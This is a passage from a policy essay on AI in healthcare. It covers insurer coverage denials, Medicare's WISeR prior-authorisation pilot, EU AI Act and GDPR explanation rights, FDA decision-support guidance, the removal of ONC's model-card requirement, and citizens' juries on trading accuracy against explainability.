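Official findings are firmer but don't settle the case either. A Senate staff report of October 2024, cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason for suspicion, but the company may have changed other things in the same period.

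*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's watchdog, HHS OIG, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 organisations it examined, which run Medicare Advantage plans, denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the plans reversed 95% of those. NaviHealth, a contractor, handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when plans reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. The plans reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

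These inspectors examined admissions, and their summary doesn't mention nH Predict, whereas Lokken's family is suing over the end of a stay. The 95% is also the share of appeals that patients won, not the share of all denials that were wrong. Of every 1,000 requests, the plans denied 120. Patients appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 21. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99%, if none was. The inspectors could narrow this range by having independent doctors review a random sample of the unappealed denials.

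The inspectors also found that plans denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else. A single denial letter would not show this gap. There may be a good reason for part of it, but people have to know the gap exists before they can ask about it. HHS OIG recommends that the agency in charge of Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled them.

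An estimate of how long a patient should need care may have the same flaw as the cost score. If earlier patients went home when their insurer stopped paying, a model trained on their stays will predict past insurance decisions as if they were medical need. Even an accurate average would be a bad rule for individuals, because many patients need more days than average.

### Paying reviewers out of the savings

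Prior authorisation used to be rare in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors for each service. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Six private companies use AI to review requests in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Hanson says in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that more than a dozen procedures now need advance approval.

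Even Yaver (2026), who criticizes the pilot in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, acknowledges that paying for each service gives doctors a reason to order too many. Skin substitutes made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that Medicare spent on the selected services in 2024, according to KFF figures cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Average spending on each use had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years.

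CMS chose a sensible aim, but the way it pays the companies can reward them for refusing useful procedures as well as useless ones. According to Hanson, the Government Accountability Office found that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim."

CMS has two safeguards. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and a human clinician has to review every denial. The first works only if patients appeal. If they appealed and won as often as the Medicare Advantage patients did, a company would lose its payment for about 17% of its denials and keep it for the rest, including any that were wrong. The second works only if clinicians are willing to disagree with the software. In the vignette study on respiratory failure, biased models misled some clinicians even though the clinicians had no financial incentive to agree.

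The evidence so far shows that the pilot reduces care, but it doesn't establish whether the pilot reduces waste. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes a research letter in the medical journal JAMA that found use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with other states. Epidural steroid injections, a common treatment for back pain, fell by about 15%. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the procedures that weren't performed would have helped patients.

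Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that government records on the pilot show widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. She works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that sued CMS for the records, so her summary isn't neutral. CMS's own letters are stronger evidence, because the agency had no reason to exaggerate. Hanson says that between January and March CMS challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials. The letters don't prove that particular denials were wrong.

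Cohere Health, which runs the reviews in Texas, says it never uses its technology to deny care, only to automate approvals. But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* cites an estimate by federal and company officials that only 62% of requests in Texas succeeded at the first attempt. If software approves some requests immediately and people review the others, the software still determines who has to wait, and for a patient in pain, a wait of several weeks can be almost as bad as a refusal.

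Explaining a single decision is more useful here than in the other cases, because the coverage rules are public and the patient can appeal. If the explanation is "The notes don't show that you tried physiotherapy first", the doctor knows exactly what to send or dispute. Finding a company that denies too much still requires comparing its denials and successful appeals with other companies'.

Politicians have objected too. The National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee voted on 9 June to bar CMS from spending federal money on the pilot. A committee vote alone doesn't change the law, and in the autumn patients in the six states still needed approval.

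### Surveys, experts and elected bodies

The kidney survey, the Liver Advisory Group and the House committee are three sources of values for sharing out care. Of the three, only surveys put a specific trade-off to ordinary people and turn their answers into numbers. But the results depend on who answers. The people who ranked the kidney patients were 37 years old on average and none was over 70, so hardly any of them were as old as the 70-year-old patients they ranked.

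A majority preference can also be unjust. In the first kidney survey, nine people said a criminal record should count and four said it should not. That met the researchers' requirement that more people favor an attribute than oppose it. They left it out only because they kept the three most popular attributes. A former prisoner could reasonably say that no number of votes should move him down a list for a kidney.

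Heavy drinking is a harder case. If it makes a transplant more likely to fail, doctors can include that in their estimate of the benefit. But respondents may also have given drinkers lower priority because they blamed them for their illness, and the survey can't separate the two motives. Asking people first which facts should count doesn't solve the problem, because the majority would decide that too. Protecting patients requires a rule made beforehand, such as a ban on considering race or criminal record, regardless of the survey results.

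Experts are better than the public at estimating how long patients will live and at seeing the consequences of a five-year limit, but they have no special authority on what those years are worth. Freedman and colleagues make this point about patients with small children, since medical training doesn't seem to help anyone decide how much having small children should matter. The public also can't easily remove an advisory group whose judgement it dislikes.

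Elected bodies should settle the general aim and which facts may never count in deciding who gets care, because voters can remove politicians. They are poorly suited to settling the details. The House committee could vote to stop paying for WISeR, but it would not have worked out which back injections are worthwhile. Elected majorities can be as unfair to a minority as survey majorities, so patients also need rights that a court can enforce.

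Within those limits, surveying people, including plenty of patients, after they have heard from experts seems the best way to settle a question like how much weight to give life-years beyond the first five. The health system should then publish the results for each age group, race and blood type before it adopts the policy.

The health system also has to decide how to account for people who disagreed with the majority. If two kidney patients have weights of 3 and 1, a quarter of the public would choose the second, but software that always follows the higher weight will never choose him when the two are otherwise tied. A lottery that gave him a one in four chance would match the survey more closely. Some people will dislike leaving a kidney to chance, but the number of transplants would be the same, and he would have some hope of getting one.

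## Setting public rules for explanation and disclosure

Patients, doctors and hospitals can insist on an explanation only where the law gives them a right to one. The European Union has passed rules that will require more disclosure, but has postponed most of them. The United States government has repealed its main disclosure rule for predictive tools in health records.

### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

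Most of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, developers must make these systems clear enough for the organisations that use them, such as hospitals, to interpret the output. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance, ignore its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority.

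A developer could meet these duties without explaining any individual alert. The instructions must describe any ability the system has to explain its output, but the Act doesn't require the system to have that ability. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Act sets no specific level of explainability and requires documentation for users rather than explanation tools.

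The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

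| Type of high-risk system | Example | Duties start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed by use, in Annex III | Software that sorts emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| Covered by product-safety law, in Annex I | Medical-device software that needs an independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices therefore get the later date, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms. The Omnibus moved machinery to a separate regime but left medical devices directly under the Act. It also allows the European Commission to limit individual requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the Commission may reduce some duties on medical devices before they take effect.

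A model put on the market before the new duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, so hospitals can keep buying and using it. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The exemption could matter a great deal for sepsis models, many of which are already in use. It is unclear whether retraining one on a hospital's own records counts as a significant change in design.

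Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, but only for systems listed in Annex III. When a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone who believes it harms her health, safety or rights, the organisation using the system must explain what part it played and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes software used to decide who is eligible for public healthcare, price health insurance, sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients. The Copenhagen software that detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls would probably be covered, and a score that determines who is seen first in an emergency department might be, but a sepsis alert on an ordinary ward probably would not.

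The Omnibus did not formally postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is outside the delayed chapter. But the right covers only systems classed as high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III don't apply until December 2027, so patients will probably have little use for the right before then.

### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own and that significantly affect people. Those people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Abgrall and colleagues reported in 2024 that experts still disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

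The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested that she might not pay. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Sending her the algorithm or a complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see.

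The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which in a hospital might be "Your score would have stayed below the cut-off if your lactate had been normal." A patient could understand this and use it to check whether the laboratory had mixed up her blood sample, but she would not learn from it why the hospital had chosen that cut-off.

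The ruling applies only to automated decisions, and with most clinical systems a doctor decides. But in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a hospital whose doctors almost always follow the software might have to give its patients an explanation even though a doctor signs every order. No ruling has yet applied this reasoning to a clinical alert.

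### Explaining a tool to avoid regulation

In the United States, an explanation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. A 2016 law excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. One condition, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

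The FDA's current reading of this test is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

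A sepsis alert may fail the test however good its explanation is. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now treats time-critical use as a reason to doubt that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. This is sensible, because a doctor with a collapsing patient has no time to study a chart of contributing factors. The agency also considers how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. But the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", and a developer might argue that an alert several hours ahead leaves plenty of time for review.

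The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. In the vignette study on respiratory failure, heat maps did little to help them do so. The law also concerns what the software is intended to do, and does not require the developer to test whether doctors who read the explanation reject bad advice more often. A developer can therefore supply an explanation that may not protect anyone and avoid having to show the FDA that its product is safe and effective.

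The new guidance also makes it easier to sell software that names only one treatment. Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of treatments. Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA now won't enforce its device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions. A list is pointless when only one treatment makes sense, but a doctor who sees only one option is less likely to ask what her patient prefers.

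The exemption covers only tools for professionals. The FDA says its existing policies continue to apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers.

### Two years of compulsory model cards

A separate American rule covered information about the tools built into electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified products to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. The National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use them.

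In late 2023, ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. Developers had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, in effect a compulsory model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the contents: who developed and funded the tool, what it produces, what it is and isn't for, what data the developer trained and tested it on, and whether it uses demographic or social information. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language version from the record system. Developers had to supply all this by 31 December 2024.

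A year later, ONC proposed to withdraw the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* lists a lack of demonstrated clinical utility among the agency's reasons. In a letter to the agency about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label.

ONC adopted this part of the proposal but dropped many of its other planned cuts. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Both end on 28 December 2026, so compulsory model cards will have lasted almost exactly two years.

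ONC relied partly on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since a nurse answering an alert won't open a page about training data. The people who most need that page are on the committee that decides whether to buy or keep the system. A few careful readers there could protect thousands of patients, but counting clicks on the ward would miss them.

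Hospitals can still ask for the same information, but they will have to negotiate for it. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports objections from hospitals and clinicians that the change shifts the work of vetting AI onto them. ONC's own analysis, cited in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of directly cutting prices. A large university hospital can probably write a disclosure clause into its contract and employ someone to read the result, but a small rural hospital may not be able to do either. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

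### State laws on coverage decisions

Several American states have passed laws on insurers' use of AI, mostly regulating who makes the decision. The best known is California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. Under the act, an insurer's software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely only on group data. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed laws with similar aims.

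The rule about individual circumstances should stop an insurer from relying on an average length of stay alone. The rule about who decides is weaker than it sounds, because an insurer can comply by having a doctor quickly approve the software's suggestions. To find out whether this happens, a state has to compare how often reviewers disagree with the software.

The state laws also don't cover many of the patients in the best-known disputes, because federal law overrides most state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage plans. A law like California's would generally not have helped the plaintiffs suing over nH Predict.

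### After one sepsis alert

Suppose that a hospital's system alerts at a predicted risk of 10%, and a woman on a ward scores 14%. A nurse examines her and a doctor orders antibiotics. She turns out not to have sepsis and has a severe reaction to the drug. The rules above would entitle the people involved to the following:

| Who is asking | In the EU | In the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient | A copy of her data, including a stored score; the logic behind it only if the decision counts as automated | A copy of her medical record, but no explanation of the score |
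| The doctor | From August 2028, suitable training and the authority to overrule the alert if she is responsible for oversight | The basis for the recommendation, if the developer relies on the FDA exemption |
| The hospital | From August 2028, instructions covering accuracy, limits and known risks | The source attributes until 28 December 2026, then whatever its contract provides |

The dates in the EU column assume that the software is a high-risk medical device and that the grace period for older systems doesn't apply. The patient can also ask her doctor the reason for prescribing the drug, as she could if no software had been involved. This may well be her most useful right, but the doctor can answer properly only after being told how the system works.

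In Europe, a patient may have a right to the logic behind an alert if the hospital's doctors follow nearly every alert without thinking, but she has none if her doctor considered the alert carefully. To know which is true, she would need the hospital's records of overruled alerts, and she has no obvious way to get them.

The patient, the hospital and the health system cannot point to any rule that explicitly entitles them to the reason for the 10% cut-off. Yet if the cut-off had been 20%, there would have been no alert for this patient, and she might never have had the drug.

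### Thirty-six jurors and four decisions

Legislators often assume the public wants explanations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that tested this assumption in England in 2019, with support from the Information Commissioner's Office. The juries met in Coventry and Manchester for five days each, with 36 members in all. They heard from experts, then voted on which of three systems they would prefer for each of four decisions. The most accurate system gave no explanation, the least accurate gave a full one, and the third was in between on both.

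| Decision | What jurors favoured |
| --- | --- |
| Diagnosing a stroke | Accuracy |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | Accuracy |
| Shortlisting job applicants | Explanation at least as much as accuracy |
| Offering an offender rehabilitation instead of prosecution | Explanation at least as much as accuracy |

Jurors who favoured accuracy cited the harm a wrong decision would do to people and to the efficiency of services. Those who favoured explanation said it helps people improve their chances next time and helps others find and correct bias. A rejected applicant can respond to an explanation by taking a course, but a stroke patient can do little with the knowledge that a dark patch on the scan determined the diagnosis.

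The kidney result is more surprising because matching kidneys allocates scarce care, so bias matters at least as much there as in recruitment. The jurors may have seen a good match as a medical fact. Respondents to the American kidney survey had to weigh age and drinking, and a jury that had discussed those factors first might have wanted to see the reasons for a match.

Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, and the juries had to accept that more explanation meant less accuracy. The readable pneumonia model showed that this isn't always true. The jurors also knew how accurate each system was, which patients and hospitals often don't. Their preference for accuracy is therefore a good argument for making developers publish reliable test results, but not for letting them publish nothing.

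The AI Act roughly matches the jurors' distinction. Article 86 covers recruitment, policing and access to public benefits, but not most diagnostic software.

### Useful documents, and almost nothing about values

Most of these rules provide documents to organisations, and only a few give individuals an explanation. That may be a reasonable choice, because explanations of single predictions have done little to help clinicians catch errors. A law requiring a heat map with every scan might achieve less than one requiring an accurate table of false alarms.

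Explanation methods can still help whoever inspects a model before it reaches patients. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. Anyone who saw that would realise the predictions could go wrong in a hospital with different visiting habits. Regulators could reasonably ask developers to run such checks and report the results, without requiring them to show the results to every doctor.

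Hardly anyone has to show that the documents work. The Court of Justice at least requires an explanation that the person can understand. A regulator could go further and ask developers to give their instructions to a few dozen clinicians, then test whether the clinicians can say when the system shouldn't be trusted.

The rules require even less about values. The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. The Omnibus supports this by letting hospitals process sensitive data such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary, to look for bias in the high-risk systems they use. Such group comparisons exposed the bias in the algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness. The Act also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most Annex III systems, but this requirement doesn't extend to medical devices.

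None of the American or European rules described here expressly requires developers to state how many false alarms they considered acceptable for each case caught, or who decided. None requires software that ranks treatments to account for what the patient wants. Even Abgrall and colleagues' ten-point list of what clinicians should know about a model covers fairness, privacy and liability but not the decision threshold. Voluntary value labels could supply some of this information, but developers with something to hide are the least likely to use them.

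The EU could fix part of the problem without a new law. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. It could specify in them that instructions should include the threshold and the ratio of harm to benefit behind it, so that hospitals can interpret the instructions properly. Developers who have chosen their thresholds carefully already have these figures.
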